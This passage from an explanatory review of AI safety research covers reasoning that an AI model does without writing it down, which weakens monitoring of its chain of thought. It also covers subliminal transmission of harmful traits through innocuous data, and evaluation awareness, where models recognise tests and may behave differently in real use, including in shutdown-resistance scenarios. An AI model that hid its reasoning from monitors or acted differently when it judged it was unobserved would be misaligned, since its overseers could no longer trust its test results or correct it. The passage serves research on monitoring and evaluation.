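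That estimate depends heavily on an assumption, because many of the tasks were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, which left the curve nearly flat. The horizon estimated from the real data alone was 2.5 hours, with a margin of error from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. With only one imaginary set, the estimate would have been more than an hour.

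One commenter objected that the researchers' curve did not predict these failures. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter tasks, such as sudoku, so it would be surprising if it could do days of work without writing down its reasoning. That seems reasonable, but it means the published figure of 15 to 40 minutes is partly a judgement.

The difficulty at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time depends much less on the assumption, rising from one minute without the imaginary tasks to a minute and a half with them. The horizon also varies with the kind of task, from about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to about 24 minutes for competition mathematics.

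"Think Fast" had put the horizon of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, at 3 minutes, with a range from under a minute to about an hour. Since the ranges for the two models overlap, the scores on individual sets are better evidence that Astra improved. These are some of them, all without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured-grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
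| Harder coloured-grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| What a person with a false belief will expect | 59% | 99% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Computing a hash (scrambling data step by step) | 4% | 20% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. A new prompt, which told it to answer from immediate recall without planning or checking, may have helped, but gains of 40 or 50 percentage points are probably too large for a prompt to explain. The gains also came early relative to the forecast in "Think Fast", which used data up to April 2026 and predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

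The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar jump in mathematics. Without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). No model that AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI has tracked such abilities in its tests of new models.

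Astra's 40-minute horizon measures how hard the problems are for people. It doesn't show how Astra solves them, or that it performs 40 minutes' worth of human steps. A student may spend most of that time on approaches that fail, while a model may recognise the type of problem immediately or explore several approaches at once.

### Thinking behind meaningless text

Filler tokens, which are meaningless text added to a prompt, can also help a model that writes no reasoning. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic replaced a model's reasoning with strings of dots and found no benefit. The following year, a group at New York University got small models to use the dots, but only after special training.

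Filler improves Astra's scores on some tasks. In the same time-horizon study, the researchers added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of each question. On competition mathematics, Astra's score rose from 77% with no filler to 87% with 100 numbers and about 90% with 500. On the hash task, it rose from 20% to 25% with 1,000 numbers. Filler made no clear difference on several other tasks, and adding ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points on a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers.

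The added numbers can't have stored Astra's intermediate results, because the researchers chose the numbers in advance. They give the model more tokens to process, which allows more computation in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many steps it can do in sequence. The amount of text a model is given can therefore affect how well it reasons, even if the text is unrelated to the problem. The standard test has no filler, so it may understate what a model can do without written reasoning when it has a long prompt.

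### Why better models need less text

A model's ability to reason without writing seems to grow as it gets better at predicting text. Researchers measure prediction by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | earlier text))

where the sum runs over all the tokens that actually occur. If a model gave each of them a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published some of OpenAI's own measurements and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their progress.

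Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how each stage of development at OpenAI affects a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. They found that models do this better if the pretrained model has a lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes also help. They also studied how well models control what they write, and they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

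*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, pseudonymous, 2026) presents further evidence that the two measures are strongly correlated. A correlation between models can't show by itself that better prediction causes the ability, since models with lower perplexity tend to be better in other ways. One plausible reason it would is that much human text leaves out the working. A solutions page may print only the final number, so pretraining rewards a model both for remembering that number and for working it out before writing the next token, which are the only ways to predict it reliably.

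### The dispute over Astra's design

In early September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model as a looped transformer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that if this was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that happens in a model's activations, where people can't read it.

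Other critics worried more about what would come after Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, found that several experts feared OpenAI would make the technique normal and competitors would take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had already co-written the 2025 position paper recommending that developers evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning.

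Pachocki answered that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down any long sequence of reasoning. He agreed that monitoring written reasoning was becoming less reliable but attributed this to causes other than architecture.

His figure is only partly reassuring. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could simply increase the number of passes later. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, doubted that a limit on depth matters much unless it is very low. Experts on the theory of computation had told him that a depth in the hundreds is hardly a limit.

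The LessWrong essay supports Irving with a rough estimate. In experiments with open-weight models, doubling the no-CoT time horizon took only about 1.3 times as many layers. If that held generally, doubling the number of layers would multiply the horizon by about six, so "within a factor of two" could still mean a large change in the horizon. The essay warns that other differences between the models may have distorted the result, and that repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

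Greenblatt also asked whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning within a single token. Later measurements suggest that it is, but they don't show that looping is the reason. Raschka argues that looping doesn't suppress written reasoning and that an ordinary model with more layers would have the same advantage. In a longer article, which 华尔街见闻 republished in Chinese as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he attributes Astra's shorter reasoning to fewer mistakes and less need to backtrack. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than its larger sibling Sol to reach similar results, and nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret.

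OpenAI's November study found that better prediction raises the ability to reason without text, which supports Pachocki and Raschka, but that some architectural changes do too, which supports the critics. Finding out how much looping contributed to Astra would require comparing it with an otherwise similar model without loops. An observer who only wants to know what Astra can do without writing doesn't need to answer that question, because the tests measure the ability whatever its cause.

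### Interpreting a short or missing chain of thought

An empty or short chain of thought used to be fairly good evidence that a model had done little reasoning. If GPT-5.5 had correctly answered a 30-minute mathematics problem without writing out any reasoning, one could reasonably have suspected that it had seen the problem before. Astra could easily have reached the same answer through reasoning it didn't write down.

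These tests show what a model can do when it has to answer at once, but not how it divides the work between written and unwritten reasoning when it is free to write. A model that writes three lines may have done most of the reasoning before the first of them. It may also have written little because it made no false starts, as Raschka suggests. The length of the text isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

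The inference is stronger for long tasks whose steps depend on one another. Without written reasoning, even Astra computed only a fifth of the hashes correctly, and across the whole collection of tasks it was reliable only on those that take a person up to about a minute. If it solved a new problem that needed two days of human work and wrote almost nothing, an observer should first suspect that it had found a shortcut, that it already knew the answer, or that the service had not shown all of the text.

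## Learning that behaviour shows late or not at all

A model can also keep learning during training without any change in its behaviour. In some small networks that researchers have analysed in detail, the most important learning was still going on when test scores had stopped changing. Developers usually follow a training run by testing successive checkpoints, so they may wrongly conclude from unchanging scores that the model has stopped learning.

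### A network that learned clock arithmetic

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers may start to answer new questions correctly long after they have learned their training data perfectly. Researchers call this grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happened inside one such network.

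Nanda and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 hours past a full turn, so the answer is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

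The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number a into an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. One frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. For 100 + 50 with k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4.

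Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could check how far earlier versions of the network had got with it. They used the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Lower is better. They defined two new versions of it:

- Restricted loss is the loss after the researchers delete nearly everything except the five frequencies from the network's output. It measures how well the rotation method works by itself.
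- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after they delete only the five frequencies. It measures how well the network can do from memory.

| Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

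For 8,000 epochs, someone who saw only the network's answers would have seen no change. During that time, the network was gradually relying less on memory and more on the rotation method, even for the training pairs. The memorised part apparently kept causing wrong answers on new pairs until weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights, removed it.

Nobody could have used these measures as a warning during training, because calculating them requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. The researchers also could not predict when such a jump would come. The long delay also depends on the set-up. With enough training data, the network improved on training pairs and new pairs at the same time, and without weight decay or something similar it did not grok.

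A network's final score doesn't show which method it has learned either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for this task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network succeed because of a lucky starting point.

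### Jumps that the test creates

Large language models also seem to gain some abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and pointed out that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests.

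Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 80% has learned a great deal, but its accuracy on whole ten-token answers rises by only 11 points. A further rise to 95% per token adds 49 points. If an evaluator credits a model with the ability once it gets half of the answers right, the ability will seem to appear when per-token accuracy passes 93%. A small test can also hide early learning. A model that gets 0.1% of whole answers right has about a 90% chance of getting none right on a 100-question test, which looks the same as having no ability.

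Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small transformers on eight simple tasks, including sorting and multiplication. In all eight, the log-probability of the right answer, a smooth measure, passed its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. At that earlier point the models typically got 0% to 15% of answers right, so Billa does not count the ability as acquired by then.

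Scoring only whole answers as right or wrong is reasonable for anyone who wants to use the model. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a programmer sees a sudden improvement when whole answers start coming out right. But that jump isn't evidence that anything changed suddenly inside the model.

Testing too rarely has a similar effect. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every d steps and a change takes L steps, where L is smaller than d. The chance that any checkpoint catches the change in progress is L/d. For a change that takes 8 steps and checkpoints 100 steps apart, that is 8%. Otherwise the developer has only one checkpoint from before the change and one from after it, and knows only that the change happened within those 100 steps. Billa's experiment saved checkpoints every 100 steps at first, and the largest model could already compare two-digit numbers at step 100. *Brain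 in a Vat* (2023) describes the same problem with any steeply curved measure of performance, where a few widely spaced points look like a jump. This matters for comparisons between model sizes, because developers train only a few sizes.

### Jumps that remain

Better measurement does not remove every jump. In grokking, the loss on new pairs dropped suddenly even though loss is a smooth measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in smooth metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training.

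A smooth metric can also be misleading. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises this objection to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question, so lower is better. If there are four options and each is right equally often, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5 on average, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Moving from the first to the second would look like steady progress, although neither model has learned anything about the questions.

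The same paper argues against measuring only the probability of the correct option, because a model has to tell that option apart from the wrong ones. In its comparison of models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size, some abilities still appeared only after prediction passed a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, that it describes as still showing an abrupt change in performance under other metrics.

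Chance differences between training runs can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined addition models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even when the researchers scored each model by its worst token, a smooth measure. If a developer trains one model of each size, the smaller one may land in the bad cluster and the larger one in the good cluster, producing a jump that another pair of runs might not repeat.

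A sudden change in behaviour may be real even if the learning behind it was gradual. In the clock-arithmetic network, restricted loss began to fall thousands of epochs before any learning showed in the answers. To tell whether learning was gradual, observers have to measure something inside the model, and there is no general method for finding what to measure.

### Answers that can be read early

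Billa probed the models' activations for early signs of learning. At the last checkpoint before a model learned a task, a probe could often extract the correct token even though the model mostly gave wrong answers. Billa concludes that the information was present before the model could use it to answer correctly.

The model was scored on whole answers, while the probe was scored on one token at a time. The table below shows results for the smallest model on four tasks. Its last column estimates how many whole answers would be right at the probe's accuracy, assuming errors are independent and only the digits count.

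| Task | Model: whole answers right | Probe: single tokens right | Whole answers expected at the probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy five digits | 0% | 81% | 35% |
| Reverse five digits | 2% | 83% | 39% |
| Add two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% | 42% to 56% |
| Multiply one digit by two | 44% | 76% | 44% to 58% |

For copying and reversing, a large gap remains between what the probe could read and what the model could do. For addition and multiplication, much or all of the gap may come from the scoring. A probe can also learn part of a task on its own. Billa warns that probes scored well on comparing numbers even with an untrained network.

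Billa's other early sign was the number of independent directions in which a model's activations vary. This number fell sharply near the start of training, then recovered, and on hard tasks accuracy always rose later. But the fall came within roughly the first 1,000 steps for every task, so it was bound to come before anything the model learned late. In a language model with 2.8 billion weights, the fall and recovery came about 49,000 steps before the model became reasonably good at a logic task. The sign can also be a false alarm. A model with 410 million weights showed the same fall and recovery, but its accuracy on the task peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%.

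There was no early sign on easy tasks, because the models learned them during the initial fall. Larger models generally learned the hard tasks sooner. The smallest model needed 16,000 steps to learn the hardest version of modular arithmetic, while one about 200 times larger needed 6,000. If this holds more widely, the time between the first internal signs of an ability and the ability itself will be shorter in more capable models.

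### When repeated probing misleads

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained small looped transformers on questions about chains of relations, like the one about Ann's teacher's neighbour's employer. The chains grew by one link each time a model got more than 95% of new questions right. One model received the questions as strings of arbitrary symbols and another received them as English-like sentences.

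To master chains of three links, the model with symbols needed 70 epochs and the model with sentences needed 13,055. The second model then mastered four links in only 8 epochs, although it had never got more than 3 of 40 four-link questions right during the three-link stage and got none right at the end of it. It may have spent the long stage building a general method that it then only had to apply, or it may have been able to follow four links for some time without showing it. Its behaviour doesn't support either explanation in particular. The model then spent at least another 6,400 epochs on five links and had still not passed when Lam-Muir wrote the paper.

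Lam-Muir also used probes to look for the answers to questions that a model still got wrong. There were 40 possible answers, so random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. In the model with sentences, the probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a method that used only how common each answer was. In the model with symbols, the probe was right 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the same method. Both signals are weak, and only 16 of the 40 answers contributed to the first and 21 to the second.

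Lam-Muir decided that repeating the probe at successive checkpoints to see whether the signal grew would give a meaningless result. The probe used only questions that the model still got wrong, so questions dropped out as the model learned them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe can read the answers to half of the questions 20% of the time and the other half 4% of the time, for an average of 12%. If the model learns the more readable half first, the average falls to 4%, even though the probe reads the remaining questions as well as before. If the model learns the less readable half first, the average could rise without the probe reading any question better.

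Lam-Muir then checked whether one fixed set of questions could cover even a short stretch of training. Only about 55% of the questions stayed in the group from one checkpoint to the next, and none stayed in it for the whole stage. No stretch of two or more checkpoints had enough questions for all 40 answers, so Lam-Muir never drew the curve.

This problem comes from the design and is not a limit on probing in general. Researchers can follow a fixed set of questions whether or not the model has learned them, but the probe will then increasingly read answers the model already gives, which is little evidence of what it knew beforehand. More generally, a plausible curve of internal progress can be an artefact, and researchers could not tell this from the curve alone.

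Even a strong and steady signal would not show that the model uses the information. A network's activations often contain far more information than its answer depends on. In the clock-arithmetic network, for example, the two input numbers together determine the answer, so anyone who can read both can work out the sum, whether or not the network can. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) state the general principle in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that a network can't add information to its input and can only make it easier to extract. Lam-Muir cites experiments in which networks stored properties that their task did not require.

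To show that a network uses something, researchers have to change that thing and see what happens. Nanda and colleagues did this with the five frequencies. The network did slightly better when they removed everything else from its output. When they removed the parts of its activations that carried the five frequencies, its loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Lam-Muir calls for this kind of experiment at the end of the paper.

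### What AlphaZero learned, and when

Internal learning does not always happen long before behaviour changes. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, investigated whether it had nevertheless acquired human ideas about chess, and when.

They collected positions from 100,000 games played by people and scored each one for a wide range of concepts, from simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, to more complicated ones, such as how safe the king is. They then trained probes to predict each concept's score from each of the network's 20 layers at many checkpoints, and plotted how well the probes did. A network this large might make almost anything easy to predict, so they compared the results with those of probes that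 saw only the board and probes trained to predict random numbers.

Many concepts were easier to read from AlphaZero's activations than from the board. According to Nanda and colleagues' summary, it learned many of them between steps 10,000 and 30,000 of training, and rediscovered much of human opening theory between steps 25,000 and 60,000. Its choice of moves also changed rapidly while the concepts were appearing, so someone who had only watched it play would have noticed an important change at about the right time. A second training run developed in much the same way.

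The probes added details that AlphaZero's play did not make obvious. Early in training, its estimate of who was winning depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and piece mobility became important only later. But McGrath and colleagues stress that their method shows correlation, not causation. It can also find only concepts that someone thought to look for, and the probes usually reconstructed even those imperfectly.

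*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied AlphaZero in the board game Hex and compared probes with tests of whether the program could use a concept to win. Its results suggest that the program picked up partial information about the bridge, an important pattern, well before it could use the pattern, about 60% of the way through training. The tests also checked for moves that could not affect the result, and even at the end of training the program made such moves in a quarter of those tests. A person who did this would seem not to understand the position, but the program played remarkably well.

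### Traits that readers can't find in the data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that when an observer can't see what a model has learned, reading its training data can also fail completely to reveal it. They call the effect subliminal learning, and first described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025).

Researchers told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers and used 10,000 of the rest to fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no such instruction had no comparable effect.

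More serious traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on many other subjects. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists of numbers it generated. A student trained on those filtered lists still gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers. The rate was about 8% for a student trained instead on the teacher's correct and innocent-looking reasoning about school mathematics.

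Neither people nor language models could reliably find any trace of the traits in the data. The effect also disappeared when the student and teacher were different kinds of model, which suggests that the numbers didn't contain a hidden reference to owls. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which could influence each other, probably because both came from the same starting point.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In a simple version of the argument, teacher and student begin with identical weights, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be the matrix that turns a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs on some data, which can be about anything. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the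 direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and the teacher's own change is

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least slightly towards the teacher, unless the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for that data. The theorem gives the direction of the first small step but doesn't say whether the student will move far enough for anyone to notice.

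Later tests suggest that the effect is often fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Traits spread best when the addition was neither too small nor too large, and did not spread at all when the researchers trained every weight. They used open-weight models because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Their result may not apply to the GPT models that Cloud and colleagues used.

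They also found that a trait could depend on a detail of the instructions. In one experiment, a student model learned to prefer wolves while its instructions began by calling it ChatGPT. When tested with the same opening, it mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about its favourite animal. The figure was 13% with no instructions and 1% with the model's usual instructions, which call it Qwen. An evaluator who used the usual instructions would have concluded that the student had not learned the preference.

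The obvious test question may fail to reveal the trait for other reasons. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes shifts more towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own. Even when the student names the right animal, it is not clear what it has learned. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from a teacher that hated them. When asked what animal they loved, the two groups named cats 42% and 39% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model. These students had apparently picked up the subject of cats but not the teacher's feelings about them. However, students of a teacher that hated the colour crimson rarely called it their favourite.

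Amjith and colleagues had more success examining how training had changed the weights. They compared the changes in each student with the directions that represent 12,688 English words inside the original model. The trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for the others. On a shorter list of 30 options, the trait ranked first for 25 students based on the weights, but for at most 17 based on the students' own answers. Some students had learned a colour that hardly ever showed up when an image generator used them to interpret its prompts, but it could still be identified from the weights. The method requires the weights from before and after training, which outside observers seldom have, and so far the traits have been simple ones, such as animals and colours.

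A machine with the right starting point may also learn more from the data than a human reader would. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more probable each token was for a teacher with the trait than for a neutral one. On average, five tokens in each sequence made up about 70% of the total difference. To find them, a reader needs to know which trait to look for and have a copy of the model.

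### Learning within a conversation

Learning within a conversation leaves no checkpoints to compare, but the text of the conversation can partly replace them. An observer who has the full text can cut it off after any message, add a test question and see how the model answers at that point. This doesn't affect the original conversation, and the observer can repeat it as often as necessary. Zhai's and Scalena's groups did much the same when they cut chains of thought short and forced an answer.

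If a user teaches an assistant an invented code, an observer could use this method to find out whether the assistant understood it after one, two or three examples. A test that accepts only perfectly decoded sentences would again make the learning look more sudden than it was. The observer also needs everything the assistant read, including the results of tool calls and any hidden reasoning. A visible transcript may leave out both. Missing reasoning matters because it can affect performance. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games without its earlier reasoning.

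Some apparent jumps in ability between models may be differences in this kind of learning. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, who argued that supposedly emergent abilities come from combining memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, a test that includes worked examples partly measures how well the model learns from them.

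Learning from material in a conversation can have different results from training on it. Cloud and colleagues put the owl teacher's numbers in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training the model on them. Its preference for owls did not increase, and the same was true of the other animals and trees. This is reassuring about one small model and one kind of data, but it doesn't rule out conversations having effects that a reader would miss.

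A system that kept updating its weights while in use would be harder to track. Cutting off an old conversation and adding a question would show what the system knew at the time only if the operator had saved a checkpoint from that moment. Reading the conversations might not reveal everything it had learned either. If the system trained on its own replies, the model writing the text and the model learning from it would have nearly the same weights. Cloud and colleagues found that traits can spread through innocent-looking text under that condition.

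## Systems that recognise when they are being tested

Testers can cut off a conversation and add a test question to find out what a system has learned, but this works only if the system answers as it would answer a real user. Most predictions of later behaviour from test results depend on the same assumption. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, makes that assumption unsafe, whether or not the model says it has noticed the test. Apollo Research (2026) warns in particular about models that can both recognise tests and deceive, because they might appear harmless in a test and behave differently in use.

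### What a recognisable test can establish

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem as a theorem. It needs four definitions:

- A test regime, E, is a finite procedure for interacting with a system. It can produce only a finite set of histories, H_E, where a history is a record of alternating inputs and actions. The set of all possible histories, H, is far larger.
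- A signal, Z, is anything the system can observe that carries information about E, such as the format of the questions. In symbols, I(Z; E) > 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps to predict another.
- A hypothesis, η, describes how the system would behave in every possible history, perhaps because of its aims. It gives a policy π(a | h, z), which is the probability of action a after history h if the signal is z. Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware only if its policy depends on Z. This is stricter than the ordinary meaning, since a model could recognise a test and behave no differently.
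- The indistinguishability set of a hypothesis contains every hypothesis that gives all possible results under E the same probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only histories in H_E, that some hypotheses let the policy depend on Z, and that two hypotheses agree throughout H_E but differ elsewhere. The evaluator then cannot use any result under E to distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of any history the test could produce depends on the evaluator's inputs, the signals and the system's actions. The inputs and signals are the same under both hypotheses, and the actions are equally probable because the hypotheses agree throughout H_E. Every history therefore has the same probability under both, and so does every score calculated from the histories.

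The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and Moore's boxes already showed that there are always pairs of systems that a finite test cannot distinguish. An evaluator can normally draw test questions at random from real use and estimate how often the system misbehaves there. A signal that lets the system detect the test defeats this method, because the system may then answer the same questions differently in use. Asking more questions under the same test conditions won't help.

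Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated robot that has to cross a grid without touching lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In use, they are there only half the time. One control program avoids the lava regardless, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first program failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A test without guardrails would have exposed the difference immediately, but only an evaluator who suspected that guardrails mattered would think to run one. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to follow one harmless rule when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they didn't, which confirms that real models can have policies of this kind.

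The theorem does not show that any existing system hides anything, and Santos-Grueiro says that it is not a universal impossibility result. Tests can still find faults and measure how reliable a system is under the tested conditions. The theorem also applies to systems that have no intention of hiding anything. For example, a program that had learned to steer by the guardrails would pass the tests but fail once the guardrails were removed.

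A second result limits how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ. Let V be the largest difference between the two in the probability of any action, and let I be the information that everything the system observes gives about whether it is in a test. If tests and real use are equally common, and I is in natural units, then

V ≤ √(2I).

Suppose the only clue available to a system lets it guess correctly 60% of the time whether it is being tested. The frequency of any behaviour could then differ by up to 20 percentage points between tests and real use, so something the system does in 1% of tests could happen in up to 21% of real cases. To guarantee a difference of no more than one percentage point, an evaluator would have to make tests so realistic that the system could guess correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

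### Measuring the ability

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Joe Needham and colleagues published an early benchmark in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a newer one for leading models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research had also found the ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

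A model that can identify a test when asked might never do so unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both how well four models could tell tests from real use and how inclined they were to do so. The models were acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory.

Evaluators can also count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, though the count depends on which remarks qualify. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) grades remarks from hedged ("this might be a test") to confident ("this is likely a test"), and also includes comments about being in a simulated environment. Counting only the confident remarks would give a lower figure for the same transcripts.

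Researchers can use probes to check whether a model's activations distinguish test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated the two in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen test prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Such a probe may detect only the prompts' format, and its success does not show that the model uses the distinction.

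Anthropic measures evaluation awareness by combining internal evidence with a judgement about whether the awareness affected the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the process. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The table shows Anthropic's figures on this measure, along with two figures that measure something else.

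| Model | What evaluators counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test | about 29% |
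| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Episodes of one AISI test in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% |

The fifth row comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which adds that awareness rose sharply in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI, such as resisting shutdown. 凤凰网 reported the last figure, which comes from AISI's testing before the model's release. It also reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

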